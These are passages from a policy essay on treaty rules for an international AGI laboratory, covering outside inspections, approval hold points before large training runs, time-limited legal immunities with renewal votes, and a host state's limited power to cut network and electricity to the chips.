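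**Outside inspection.** Inviolability need not prevent inspections, because a treaty can include advance consent to them. The inspectors could be staff from several members' AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test companies' models) and experts from countries outside the project. They would run their tests on the laboratory's machines and take no copies of the model weights.

Inspectors who can only write reports might be easy to ignore, so an AI laboratory could be required to get their approval before its largest training runs and before anyone outside used a new model. The French nuclear regulator set similar hold points for ITER. Since a hostile member might use its inspectors to cause delay, a refusal could lapse after 30 days unless inspectors from at least three countries voted to renew it.

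Nobody can predict what an AI laboratory will be able to do in fifteen years, which is a good reason to grant it immunities only for a limited term. Forethought's proposal for an AGI project modelled on Intelsat is also designed to avoid locking in major decisions. Intelsat did this by making its first agreements temporary.

If the immunities expired unless every member renewed them, the host could demand large concessions by threatening to withhold its vote. But if ending them required every member's agreement, one government could keep a dangerous laboratory beyond the reach of the law. The treaty could instead require a two-thirds vote every five years to renew the immunity from lawsuits and regulation. Ownership and immunity from seizure would continue whatever the result, so a laboratory that lost the vote could be sued and regulated, but the host could not seize its weights.

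These rules all assume that the laboratory cooperates. If the Director-General refused to admit the inspectors while a dangerous model was running, only the host would have police at the site. At an AI laboratory, the emergency powers that CERN's hosts have would give officials physical access to the model's weights. The treaty could instead allow the host only to disconnect the site from outside networks and cut the electricity to the chips, with an arbitrator reviewing the decision within three days. A hostile host could still misuse that power to interrupt the work, but it would have no lawful way to copy the model.
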